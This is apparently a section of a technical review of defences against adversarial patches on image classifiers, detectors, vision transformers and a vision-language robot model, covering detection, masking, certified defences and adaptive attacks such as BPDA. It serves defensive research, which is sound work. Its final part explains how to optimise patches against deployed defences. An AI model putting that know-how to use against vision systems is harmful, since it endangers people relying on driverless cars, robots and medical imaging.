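Spreading attention raised scores under attack by 8 to 11 points and lowered scores on clean pictures by 1 to 3 points. Making the penalty five times as strong lowered both scores on MVTec AD, to 80.1 and 64.1, so spreading attention more does not always help.

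However, Nafez and colleagues attacked the models by adding faint noise to the whole image, and all these models had been adversarially trained against such noise. The noise changes every token slightly, whereas a patch changes a few tokens completely. Spreading attention lowers the share that any one query gives to the patch, but it also lets the patch influence queries that would otherwise have ignored it.

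This may explain an apparent disagreement between two papers. Nafez and colleagues regard narrow attention, which they liken to convolutional networks with small receptive fields, as a weakness, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that models with wide receptive fields are the most vulnerable to patches. How far attention reaches and how evenly it is distributed are separate properties. Equal attention across the whole picture gives a 16-token patch 8% of every token's attention, while local attention gives the patch none from distant tokens but possibly a great deal from nearby ones. The safest arrangement against a patch would probably combine short reach with even weights, roughly as PoolFormer's pooling does.

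Another option is to make different tokens attend to different places. Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, observed that attention often rests on very few tokens, which they call token overfocusing. They penalised similarity between the rows of the attention matrix, and accuracy rose by 2.4% on pictures with noise, blur and similar corruption, and by 0.4% on clean pictures. A patch that captures attention makes the rows alike, because many queries favour the same few keys, and the penalty targets this similarity. Unlike smoothing, it doesn't require any single row to be flat. But it applies only during training, on pictures without a patch, and doesn't limit how an attacker can change the rows afterwards.

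## Locating the patch from internal signals and neutralising it

Feature norm clipping and attention restriction change the model's calculations on every picture, even those without a patch. A defender can instead use unusual activations or attention to find the patch, and then cover it, alter it or reject the picture. Most clean pictures then pass through unchanged, but an undetected patch keeps its full effect.

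Clipping provides a baseline for judging methods that search for the patch. With $\alpha=1.1$, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy under the patch of Brown and colleagues from 0.3% to 59.6%. If covering a detected patch restored accuracy to 70%, the search would have to find about 85% of patches to match clipping. On clean pictures, clipping lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. A system that gives no answer after an alarm would lose the same amount of accuracy if it raised false alarms on 3.7% of clean pictures.

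With universal patches, an average detection rate can be misleading, because a detector that overlooks a pattern once may overlook it almost every time.

### Many thresholds on the first layer

Several detectors choose one level of activation and look for dense areas above it. The best level depends on the model, the pictures and the attack, and an attacker who knows it can try to stay below it. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, use 20 levels and look at how the pattern of strong activations changes from one to the next:

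1. Add up the channels of the first convolutional layer at each position, which gives a single map.
2. Set thresholds at 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the map's maximum, and mark the positions that reach each one.
3. Group neighbouring marked positions into clusters and discard isolated ones.
4. For each threshold, record the number of marked positions, the number of clusters, the average distance between points in a cluster, and how much this distance varies between clusters.
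5. Feed these 80 numbers to a small trained network, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

Because the thresholds depend on the maximum, a patch can change which positions are counted anywhere in the picture. If it raises the maximum from 10 to 20, the 30% threshold rises from 3 to 6, and ordinary positions with a value of 5 no longer reach it. In patched pictures, the number of marked positions starts to fall at lower thresholds than in clean ones.

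The main classification test used ResNet-50 and image-specific patches 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the picture. The detector was trained only on pictures with one patch. The table gives its accuracy on equal numbers of clean pictures and successful attacks, so guessing would score 50%. Themis uses a single activation threshold and checks whether covering a suspicious area changes the model's answer. Jedi does the same with areas of high entropy, meaning unusually varied pixel values.

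| Patches per picture | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 97.7% | 89.1% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 57.8% | 80.0% |

Themis is slightly better against one patch but much worse against two, probably because the second patch still fools the model when Themis covers the first. The number of thresholds matters less than one would expect from the design. In a test that also included unsuccessful attacks, SpaNN scored 93.4% with four thresholds and 96.6% with 20.

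An accuracy of 96.7% means that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to about 6.7%. If the two rates are equal and one picture in a thousand contains a patch, a million pictures produce about 970 correct alarms and 33,000 false ones. SpaNN doesn't repair pictures, so after each false alarm, either the picture gets no answer or somebody has to check it.

SpaNN also detects patches that fail to fool the model, with 96.4% accuracy, compared with 59.2% for Themis and 49.8% for Jedi. This can warn a defender before an attack succeeds, but rejecting such an image discards a correct prediction.

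In object detection, Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested a natural-looking patch that the detector had not seen in training. Accuracy was 90.2% on INRIA Person, a collection of photographs of people, and 86.1% on Pascal VOC. They also tested a universal patch, a ready-made "electric guitar" pattern 50 pixels wide, on ResNet-50 and again found good detection. But this patch fooled the network on only 21.5% of pictures, so the test is weak evidence about stronger universal patches.

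The small network must be retrained for each dataset, but it doesn't need examples of patches. When Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained it on clean images, with random numbers in place of attacks, it still scored 93.8% against single patches on ImageNet.

### Masking regions that are too active

An alarm is of limited use to a car that has to keep driving. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, therefore cover the patch and let the model continue. Their method, Z-Mask, compares each activation $h$ with the usual range of its channel:

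$$z=\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from 500 clean pictures. In a channel with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an activation of 5 has a z-score of 6.

Clean pictures also contain isolated extreme values, so Z-Mask averages the z-scores over large windows, then over smaller ones, and multiplies the results. A single extreme value almost vanishes in the large window's average, so the product stays small, while a patch-sized region remains visible.

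Z-Mask does this in several layers and combines the results into a shallow heatmap $H_S$ and a deep heatmap $H_D$. The shallow one has sharp outlines but also highlights ordinary objects. The deep one is blurred but separates patches from objects better, because strong activations from ordinary objects tend not to carry through to deeper layers. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that a patch's relative effect grows with depth. Z-Mask uses $H_D$ to choose the region and $H_S$ to outline it, which gives a mask $\tilde M$ with values between 0 and 1. It then computes the average strength inside the mask:

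$$d=\frac{\lVert H_S\odot H_D\odot\tilde M\rVert_1}{\lVert\tilde M\rVert_1}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. If $d$ exceeds a threshold chosen using clean and patched training images, Z-Mask blacks out every pixel where $\tilde M$ is above 0.5. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged.

Rossolini and colleagues made universal patches for three object detectors and three segmentation models. They also tested a random patch of the same size, which hides part of the picture without attacking the model. The table gives results for the largest patches they used, as mean average precision for the detectors and overlap with the correct labelling for the segmentation models, both in percent.

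| Model | Clean: none | Clean: Z-Mask | Random patch: none | Random patch: Z-Mask | Attacked: none | Attacked: Z-Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 35.7 | 35.7 | 30.8 | 30.1 | 16.4 | 30.0 |
| SSD | 26.4 | 25.3 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 7.2 | 20.5 |
| RetinaNet | 35.9 | 35.5 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 28.3 | 30.5 |
| DDRNet | 77.8 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 73.1 | 53.2 | 69.1 |
| BiseNet | 68.7 | 68.4 | 65.3 | 65.0 | 22.0 | 62.1 |
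| ICNet | 78.5 | 78.5 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 74.7 |

On every model except DDRNet, Z-Mask brings the score under attack to within about three points of the undefended model's score with a random patch. Most of the remaining loss therefore comes from the patch hiding part of the scene. Clean scores fall by at most 1.1 points, so false alarms are either rare or mostly harmless. DDRNet loses three points when the patch is random, possibly because Z-Mask masks a region that was not adversarial.

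Z-Mask detected all the adversarial patches in this test, but so did two simpler methods that add up the activations of a single layer. Printed patches were slightly harder to detect. Rossolini and colleagues compared more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches from the APRICOT dataset with 1,000 clean pictures from the COCO dataset. With Faster R-CNN, Z-Mask gave a random APRICOT picture a higher score than a random COCO picture 98.6% of the time, compared with 97.5% and 96.0% for the simpler methods. Other differences between the two datasets may have made the patches easier to detect.

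### Finding unusual tokens

Detectors for transformers can use either attention or tokens. *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studied patches that attack attention. The patches covered 1% to 3% of the image and reduced accuracy to 0%. They were active in only a few layers, so a detector that averages attention over all layers could miss them. For example, if a patch draws 90% of the attention in two of twelve layers and 1% in the others, its average share is only about 16%.

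Liu and colleagues report that their defence detects more than 95% of patches. Their abstract gives no threshold, false-alarm rate or accuracy after detection. The 95% figure is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that flagged every picture would detect every patch.

*STRAP-ViT* describes a search for unusual tokens before the first transformer layer. It applies the softmax to the entries of token $t$ and compares the resulting distribution $p_t$ with $q_t$, the average distribution at the same position in clean pictures. The score is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

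$$s_t=\sqrt{H\!\left(\frac{p_t+q_t}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p_t)+H(q_t)}{2}}$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is higher when a distribution is more evenly spread. The score ranges from 0, when the two distributions are the same, to 0.83, when they do not overlap. For example, the two-entry distributions $p_t=(0.9,\,0.1)$ and $q_t=(0.5,\,0.5)$ give a score of 0.32.

*STRAP-ViT* reports that tokens touched by a patch have higher entropy than others. This is hard to reconcile with Hongwei Yu and colleagues' account, in which universal patches produce tokens with large norms in the early layers, because increasing a token's norm without changing its direction makes its softmax distribution less even and so lowers its entropy. STRAP-ViT's divergence measure can detect either a rise or a fall in entropy, so the defence does not depend on which account is right.

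A defender can use clean pictures to set the score's threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate. The experiments instead specify the number $K$ of highest-scoring tokens to alter, between two and eight. If the defence always alters $K$ tokens, it slightly changes every clean picture, as clipping does, but only in 1% to 4% of the tokens. On ViT-B, clean accuracy fell from 80.5% to 80.1% on ImageNet and from 90.4% to 88.6% on Caltech-101, a smaller dataset.

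The defence alters each selected token with a random combination of three operations. One limits the token's norm, one shrinks and shifts the token, and one applies a softmax to its entries. The randomness makes it harder for an attacker to design a patch for a particular alteration. Some combinations may be ineffective, however. If the defence applies only the norm limit, and that norm is Euclidean, layer normalisation cancels its effect on the first attention step.

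On ViT-B, the defence raised ImageNet accuracy under attack by patches 50 pixels wide from 1.2% to 78.3% for Brown and colleagues' attack, and from 0.3% to 78.5% for *LaVAN*. Such patches touch at least 16 tokens and the defence alters at most eight, so disrupting part of a patch seems to be enough when the attacker has not prepared for the defence.

The results for multiple patches are less reliable. The figures for two, three and four patches match those for single patches from another attack to the last digit. Only the five-patch result appears to be separate, with accuracy rising from 3.1% to 73.4%. One accuracy elsewhere in the paper is 100.3%, so the tables probably contain other errors.

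### Filtering without finding

*Filtered-ViT* describes a defence that filters every pixel before the picture reaches the transformer. It doesn't try to locate the patch, so it has no detection threshold and raises no alarms. The filter replaces each pixel's colour with a weighted median of the colours around it, using the same formula as the robust alternative to averaging in attention. Surrounding pixels count for more if they are close, have a similar colour or receive more of the model's attention. The filter tries windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and gives the most weight to the result that best fits its surroundings.

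In a picture 224 pixels wide, a patch covering 1% is about 22 pixels wide. For more than half of its pixels, even the largest window lies entirely inside the patch, so the filter can smooth the pattern but cannot replace it with the background. For a 4% patch, this is true of about three quarters of the pixels.

After filtering, the transformer classifies many copies of the picture, each showing only a small part of it, and a vote over these classifications decides the final label. Smoothed-ViT, an earlier defence, uses the same vote without the filter. Both defences were tested on ImageNet pictures with *LaVAN* patches in the corners.

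| Patches | Robust: Filtered-ViT | Robust: Smoothed-ViT | "Clean": Filtered-ViT | "Clean": Smoothed-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 53.2% | 43.8% | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| Four of 1% | 46.3% | 31.2% | 79.8% | 63.3% |
| One of 4% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 67.5% | 64.7% |

The filter adds 15.1 points against four small patches but only 1.4 against one large patch with the same total area, as one would expect from a filter with small windows.

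"Robust" accuracy in this table requires the right class to win the vote by a set margin, which is stricter than the usual count of correct answers. "Clean" accuracy also departs from its usual meaning, because it falls as the patches grow even though an unaltered picture contains no patch. It is therefore unclear how much filtering lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

*Filtered-ViT* also describes two medical images in which harmless objects or distortions mislead a model much as a patch does. An ordinary transformer mistook a pacemaker for a lung mass in 74% of trials, and the filtered one in 36%. With the filter, the error rate for a distortion in a brain scan fell from 85% to 58%. The remaining error rates are far too high for medical use.

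### Testing an edit before using it

High attention is an ambiguous signal on a robot, because the arm, the gripper and the object it is handling also attract attention. In RECLAIM, Zhu and colleagues edit each suspicious region and use the model's response to decide whether to keep the edit. The method needs no training and works as follows:

1. Track the model's attention over time and look for places where it stays high, giving less weight to areas where the robot's joint positions place the arm and gripper.
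2. Select up to five suspicious boxes.
3. Try nine edits in each box, including grey filling, blurring and inpainting, which fills the box with colours from its surroundings.
4. Discard edits that do not reduce attention to the box enough. Also discard an edit unless a different kind of edit in the same box leaves a similar pattern of attention over the rest of the scene.
5. Apply the best remaining edit, or leave the picture alone if none passes.

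The ranking in the last step uses the score

$$J=r+\lambda\,\frac{\Delta H}{s+|\Delta H|}$$

Here $r$ is the relative fall in attention to the box, and $\Delta H$ is the fall in the model's uncertainty about its next action. The constant $s$ comes from normal pictures, and $\lambda$, set to 0.3, keeps the second term from dominating.

RECLAIM repeats the full search every 20 control steps and normally keeps the chosen edit between searches. Zhu and colleagues tested it on OpenVLA in 40 simulated tasks, with patches made in advance. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot completed its task. The adversarial patch comes from Wang and colleagues' attack, and the shuffled patch has the same pixels in random order.

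| Picture | All tasks: none | All tasks: RECLAIM | Long tasks: none | Long tasks: RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.75 | 67.50 | 50.00 | 30.00 |
| Grey square | 67.92 | 59.17 | 53.33 | 28.33 |
| Shuffled patch | 69.58 | 61.25 | 43.33 | 18.33 |
| Adversarial patch | 0.00 | 52.92 | 0.00 | 38.33 |

RECLAIM recovers about three quarters of the performance lost under attack. PAD, which locates patches from pixel statistics and a separate segmentation model, reached 40.83%. Against three other attacks, including the one by Lu and colleagues, RECLAIM's success rates were between 38.33% and 54.58%.

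False alarms make the robot fail more often in long tasks. In clean trials, successes fell from ten to six, but there were only 20 trials. The evidence is stronger for the two harmless patches, with 60 trials each, where successes fell from 32 to 17 and from 26 to 11. The edits hardly overlapped the harmless patches, so they probably damaged other parts of the scene. This may also be why the robot completed more long tasks with the adversarial patch than with the grey square, since RECLAIM could edit the adversarial patch instead of other parts of the scene.

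Zhu and colleagues tested individual edits. When they simply filled all suspicious boxes with grey, the robot's success rate under attack was only 7.08%. Leaving out the robot's geometry mattered much less, giving a success rate of 50.42%.

With the defence, a control step takes 549 milliseconds on average, about twice as long as without it. That average includes a pause of nearly six seconds at each full search. A simulator can wait that long, but a real robot would have to stop or continue with an old edit.

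RECLAIM also transferred poorly to another robot model, NORA, which completed 61.25% of tasks without a patch, 37.08% under attack, and 40.12% under attack with the defence.

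## Defences with provable guarantees

Tests of feature norm clipping and RAM's attention cap cover only the patches the testers made, and a stronger patch may exist. Clipping does not rule out a patch that turns all 49 vectors in ResNet-50's last feature map slightly towards the wrong class. RAM's cap applies to each layer separately, so the patch's content can still build up in the other tokens across layers.

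A proof that a patch cannot change the model's prediction requires limits on how many parts of the calculation the patch can affect and how much each part can contribute to a wrong answer.

### Few corrupted features with limited evidence

BagNet resembles ResNet-50, but many of its filters are one position wide instead of three, so each feature vector depends on only a small square of the picture. *DetectorGuard* (2021) lists three versions, with receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, compared with 483 for ResNet-50. Xiang and colleagues calculate how many positions a patch can affect in each direction:

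$$w=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

Here $p$ is the width of the patch, $r$ the width of the receptive field and $s$ the distance between neighbouring receptive fields, all in pixels. The brackets mean rounding up. In BagNet-17, $r$ is 17 and $s$ is 8, so a patch 32 pixels wide (2% of the picture) affects a window of at most 6 by 6 positions, or 36 of the map's 676 feature vectors. For ResNet-50, the formula gives a window 17 positions wide, but the map is only seven wide.

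Clipped BagNet (2020) is the simplest way to turn this into a guarantee. It computes a logit $u$ for every class at every position and replaces it with $\tanh(0.05u-1)$, which lies between −1 and 1. A logit of 60 becomes 0.96 and a logit of 600 becomes 1.00, so a patch gains almost nothing from extreme values.

At each position, a patch can at most raise the wrong class's score to 1 and lower the right class's score to −1. Over 36 positions, it can therefore give the wrong class an advantage of at most 72. Suppose the other 640 positions add up to −300 for "banana" and −400 for "toaster". In the worst case, the totals become −336 and −364, and "banana" still wins. If "banana" leads every other class by more than 72 outside the patch, wherever the patch is placed, no patch of this size can change the answer.

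The bound has to be fixed in advance, unlike the threshold in feature norm clipping, which the patch itself can raise.

Clipped BagNet's certified accuracy on ImageNet is only 7.1% for a 2% patch, partly because the patch's contribution still counts towards the result. PatchGuard, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, tries to remove that contribution:

1. Compute the logits at every position and set negative ones to zero. The rest is the evidence for each class.
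2. For each class, find the 6 by 6 window with the most evidence for it, and mask that window.
3. Add up the remaining evidence and choose the class with the highest total.

The masked window need not be the one with the patch. Let $t$ be the evidence for a wrong class outside the patch's window, and $e$ the evidence that the patch creates inside it. The defence removes the window with the most evidence, $e'$, which is at least $e$. What remains is

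$$t+e-e'\le t$$

The patch therefore cannot raise a wrong class above the evidence it already has in the rest of the picture, however large $e$ is.

The correct class can lose evidence to both the patch, which can reduce its evidence in one window to zero, and the defence, which may then mask another window that shows the object. Suppose "banana" has 100 units of evidence, with 12 in the patch's window and 10 in the strongest remaining window. It keeps at least 78 units. If no other class has more than 30 units outside the patch's window, no patch in that window can change the answer. The image is certified if this holds for every possible window.

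PatchGuard masks a window for every class, even in clean pictures. On the ten-class ImageNette, this lowers clean accuracy only from 95.5% to 95.0%, and it raises certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the picture from zero to 86.7%. PatchGuard takes 16.6 milliseconds per picture, compared with 12.1 for BagNet alone.

The small receptive field reduces accuracy far more than the masking does. On ImageNet, BagNet-17 classifies 56.5% of clean pictures correctly without any defence, about 20 points below ResNet-50's accuracy. A wider field improves clean accuracy but lets the patch corrupt more positions. On ImageNette, widening it from 17 to 33 pixels raised clean accuracy from 95.0% to 96.3% and lowered certified accuracy from 86.7% to 86.0%.

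### Voting over strips of the picture

For transformers, the corresponding defence keeps the patch out of most of the calculation, so that it cannot draw attention there. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues show the model one 19-pixel-wide vertical strip of the picture at a time. A strip can start at any of the 224 columns and wraps around at the edge, so each picture gives 224 strips. The transformer classifies each strip separately, and the most common class becomes the prediction.

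A patch $m$ pixels wide touches at most $\Delta=m+b-1$ strips of width $b$. For a 32-pixel patch, this is 50 of the 224. If the patch controls all 50, it can take 50 votes from the leading class and give them to a rival, which changes the margin by 100. The answer is certain if

$$n_c>n_{c'}+2\Delta$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for the leading class and $n_{c'}$ the number for the runner-up. Two invented pictures show the difference:

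| | Votes for "banana" | Votes for "lemon" | Votes for other classes | Margin | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 150 | 40 | 34 | 110 | "banana" wins 100 to 90 |
| Picture B | 140 | 45 | 39 | 95 | "lemon" wins 95 to 90 |

Picture A is certified and picture B is not, but a successful attack on picture B may not exist. Some of the 50 strips may not have voted for "banana" originally, and a real patch may be unable to make all 50 vote for "lemon".

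Convolutional networks can also classify strips, but they must process the blank area. A transformer can drop every token whose tile is completely hidden. A 19-pixel strip usually touches two of the 14 columns of tiles, which leaves 28 of the 196 tile tokens. Salman and colleagues found that dropping the hidden tokens made smoothed transformers 5 to 22 times faster than smoothed ResNets of similar size. The transformers were also better at recognising objects from strips.

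The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in percent and the time for a batch of 1,024 pictures.

| Model | Clean | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, no defence | 81.8 | – | – | – | 0.95 |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 | 13.4 | 7.1 | 3.1 | 3.05 |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 55.1 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 | 3.05 |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 149.5 |
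| Smoothed ViT-S | 63.5 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| Smoothed ViT-B | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, 37-pixel strips | 73.2 | 43.0 | 38.2 | 34.1 | 58.7 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, every tenth strip | 68.3 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 31.4 | 3.2 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with the similarly sized ViT-S raises certified accuracy by 13 to 14 points. Wider strips improve clean accuracy by about four points and barely reduce certified accuracy, because the model recognises more in each strip even though the patch touches more of them. Using only every tenth strip makes the defence ten times faster. It also makes the 1% and 2% figures in the last row the same, since patches 23 and 32 pixels wide both touch at most five of the remaining strips.

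A strip may miss the only part of the picture that identifies the object, so clean accuracy stays well below that of the undefended model.

### Masking twice

*PatchCleanser* hides a small part of the picture instead of most of it. It works with any classifier, including those with large receptive fields. The standard version uses 36 masks in a 6 by 6 grid, which overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. For a 32-pixel patch, each mask is 64 pixels wide and hides about 8% of the picture.

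If the classifier gives the same answer for all 36 masked copies, PatchCleanser returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes each copy that disagrees with the majority and adds every mask to it in turn. If a copy's answer never changes, PatchCleanser returns that copy's answer. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every combination of one or two masks, 666 in all. If it does and somebody adds a patch, one of the first 36 masks covers the patch, and the classifier labels that copy correctly whatever second mask follows. The first 36 labels therefore can't all agree on a wrong class. Any copy with a wrong label must still show some of the patch. Its label becomes correct when a second mask covers the patch, so the copy fails the test. The correct label always passes if it is in the minority.

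With ViT-B on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 66.4%, 62.1% and 59.0% for patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image. Clean accuracy stayed within one point of the undefended model's 84.8%. The defence took 672 milliseconds per image. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy against a 2% patch to 44.3%.

Guaranteeing only that the patch will be detected is easier. Minority Reports, an earlier defence, reached 74.3% with the same masks and patch size. But it is no help to a driverless car, because an attacker can make it raise an alarm on every picture.

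Double masking works poorly when a small detail decides the class. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, a small convolutional network had an error rate of about 3% with masks at the border of a sign, but 50% to 59% with the four masks over the centre. Speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs passed the check.

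Training on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre, raised the small network's certified accuracy from 1.7% to 53.5%. Its clean accuracy with the defence fell by only 0.6 points. The proof still holds because it places no conditions on how the classifier was trained.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most successors to PatchCleanser try to reduce its computation or extend its guarantee. *PatchCURE* (2023) combines it with PatchGuard's use of small receptive fields. The early layers have small receptive fields and run only once, so only the later layers process many masked versions. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob and Xiang, 2025) extends such guarantees to images with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

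*MRCert* addresses a problem with using certificates in deployed systems. PatchCleanser's check requires a clean image and its true label, which are available in a test set but not in deployment. A system could instead check whether every masked copy gets the same label as the unmasked image, but this check fails if a patch has fooled the classifier, because the mask that covers the patch changes the label. PatchCleanser may still recover the correct label, but it cannot certify that label.

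MRCert tests combinations of up to four masks and can certify some pictures that already contain a patch. The evaluation used 500 ImageNet pictures attacked with patches 16 pixels wide. Where the patch had fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert gave a correct and certified answer in 35.1% of cases, and PatchCURE in none. Across all 500 pictures, PatchCURE answered correctly more often, at 67.6% compared with 62.4% for MRCert. MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, or about 2.4 seconds each.

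*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest certified accuracies: 77.6%, 75.5% and 74.0% for patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image. The defence uses a single round of masks, arranged so that exactly six of them cover any possible patch. If the model's answers on the masked images disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

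Their theorems prove that enough masks cover the patch, but not that the voting rule then gives the right answer. With their settings, the formula requires 1,176 masks for a 2% patch. Suppose the six masks that cover the patch give "banana" and the other 1,170 give "toaster". The rule correctly returns "banana" because that class appears exactly six times. But if the patch fails on one more masked copy, "banana" appears seven times, and the rule returns the majority answer, "toaster". A slightly weaker patch would therefore defeat the defence. Unless a further proof excludes such cases, these figures are not certified accuracies.

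The claimed savings in computation are also doubtful. Computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but 1,176 masks is more than the 666 combinations that PatchCleanser needs at most.

The next table compares ImageNet results for a 2% patch. It includes ViP and VOT-CrossCert, two later voting defences that *MRCert* lists, and a version of PatchCleanser trained with the method from *Revisiting Image Classifier Training*, as quoted by Lyu and colleagues.

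| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CertMask (proof incomplete) | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| PatchCleanser with improved training | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| ViP | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| VOT-CrossCert | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |

Excluding CertMask, the best figure is 64.9%, from a training method published in 2023. MRCert's figure is lower partly because its check is stricter, requiring the right answer under three masks instead of two.

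### Certified and measured accuracy

Certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum, so it can rise while robust accuracy measured on one set of patches falls. On traffic signs, PatchCleanser raised the certified accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 from zero to 4.8% but lowered its measured accuracy on patched images from 76.6% to 74.6%.

Feature norm clipping achieved about 60% accuracy on ImageNet in tests with patches covering 5% of the picture. PatchCleanser with ViT-B certifies 59.0% of pictures against a 3% patch and 46.1% against an 8% patch, so its figure for a 5% patch must lie in between. Its guarantee is therefore somewhat lower than the accuracy clipping achieved in tests, even though PatchCleanser starts from a more accurate classifier. Clipping adds about 5% to the computation, while PatchCleanser runs the whole classifier at least 36 times.

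A certificate covers both universal and image-specific patches. A 32-by-32-pixel patch has 37,249 possible positions in a 224-by-224-pixel image, and the proof applies to every position and any pixel values. Certified accuracy is a pessimistic measure of robustness to universal patches because an image can fail certification even if no universal patch would fool the model on it. The failure may be due to a patch that works only on that image or to an overly cautious proof.

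Although the guarantee means that a patch cannot change the model's answer, Salman and colleagues warn that the answer can still be wrong. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but a system in use has no true labels to check its answers against.

The certificate applies only within its stated limits. A PatchGuard model built for one patch size has no guarantee against a larger patch, so a defender who doesn't know the size must assume a large one. Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. On a sample of 500 pictures, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the picture, but 49.8% when the attacker could choose any rectangle of up to that area. It was 63.2% against one square patch of 2%, and 45.8% against two of 1% each.

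## How the defences hold up when the attacker knows them

PatchCleanser's guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows about it. Feature norm clipping, attention restriction and most patch detectors have no such guarantee, and the only evidence for them is that attacks have failed. An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the tester optimised the patch badly, so the details of the attack matter as much as the resulting accuracy.

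### What a fair test involves

The tester makes a new patch with the defence in place:

$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,r}\big[\log\Pr(\hat y\mid D_r(\tilde x))\big]$$

This is Brown and colleagues' optimisation problem with two additions. The picture with the patch pasted on, $\tilde x$, passes through the defence $D$ before the network classifies it, and the average also covers the defence's random choices $r$. If the defence sits inside the network, as clipping does, the tester attacks the altered network.

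Some defences contain steps without a useful gradient. If a defence blacks out every pixel above a threshold, a tiny change in the patch usually leaves the mask exactly as it was, so the gradient doesn't show how to avoid the mask. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as if it were a smooth function $g$ with similar results:

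$$\nabla_{\tilde x}L(D(\tilde x))\approx\nabla_z L(z)\Big|_{z=D(\tilde x)}\cdot\frac{\partial g(\tilde x)}{\partial\tilde x}$$

If the defence changes most pictures only slightly, $g(x)=x$ is often good enough, and the attacker then ignores the defence in the backward pass.

With a random defence, the gradient from one run may be misleading for the next, so the attacker averages gradients over several runs. In *DIFFender*, Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) combined this averaging with BPDA to attack their own defence. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, which generates images from noise. It adds noise to the input image, removes the noise under two different text prompts, treats the regions where the results differ as the patch, and repaints them.

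The tester should also vary the loss and the patch's starting point. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) tested universal adversarial training (UAT), an earlier method that trains a network and a universal patch together. The network kept 41% accuracy against patches optimised from random noise, but only 9% against patches that started as a piece of a photograph.

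Published results for local gradient smoothing vary just as widely. *STRAP-ViT* lists an accuracy of 70.6% for it and describes no attack adapted to it. Accuracy was at least 50.4% when Kang and colleagues attacked the defence with BPDA on Inception-V3, but at most 1.7% when Yu and colleagues used exact gradients on the same network.

For digital watermarking, the order is reversed. It kept about 30% on Inception-V3 in Yu and colleagues' test and 1.2% in Kang and colleagues'. The tests differed in the defence as well as the attack. Kang and colleagues' version lost far less clean accuracy, so it probably masked less of each picture.

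Comparing a defence's scores under adaptive and non-adaptive attacks can reveal that it works mainly by hiding its gradients. In *RADAP*'s (2023) face recognition tests, adversarial training (DOA) and a two-stage method abbreviated "PC", probably PatchCleanser, scored about the same under both kinds of attack. *RADAP* concludes that neither hides its gradients, which is plausible, but a poor adaptive attack would also leave the scores unchanged.

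### Small gradients in a clipped network

Clipping has a gradient, so the tester doesn't need BPDA. But clipping shrinks the gradient at the patch, and ResNet-50 has 16 clipping layers. If each layer multiplied the gradient by 0.8 and nothing in between enlarged it, 2.8% would remain. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient would then move 36 times more slowly, but one that uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient would not slow down.

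The main paper on clipping doesn't report the optimiser, the number of steps or the number of restarts. Several checks could show whether its 60% robust accuracy on ImageNet reflects a strong defence or slow optimisation:

- Run the attack for longer, with different step sizes and several restarts, until accuracy stops falling.
- Keep clipping in the forward pass but ignore it in the backward pass. If this approximate gradient produces a stronger patch than the exact one, the exact gradient was a poor guide.
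- Try patches made on other networks, and patches found without gradients. If either beats the white-box patch, the white-box optimisation has failed, since its attacker knows more.
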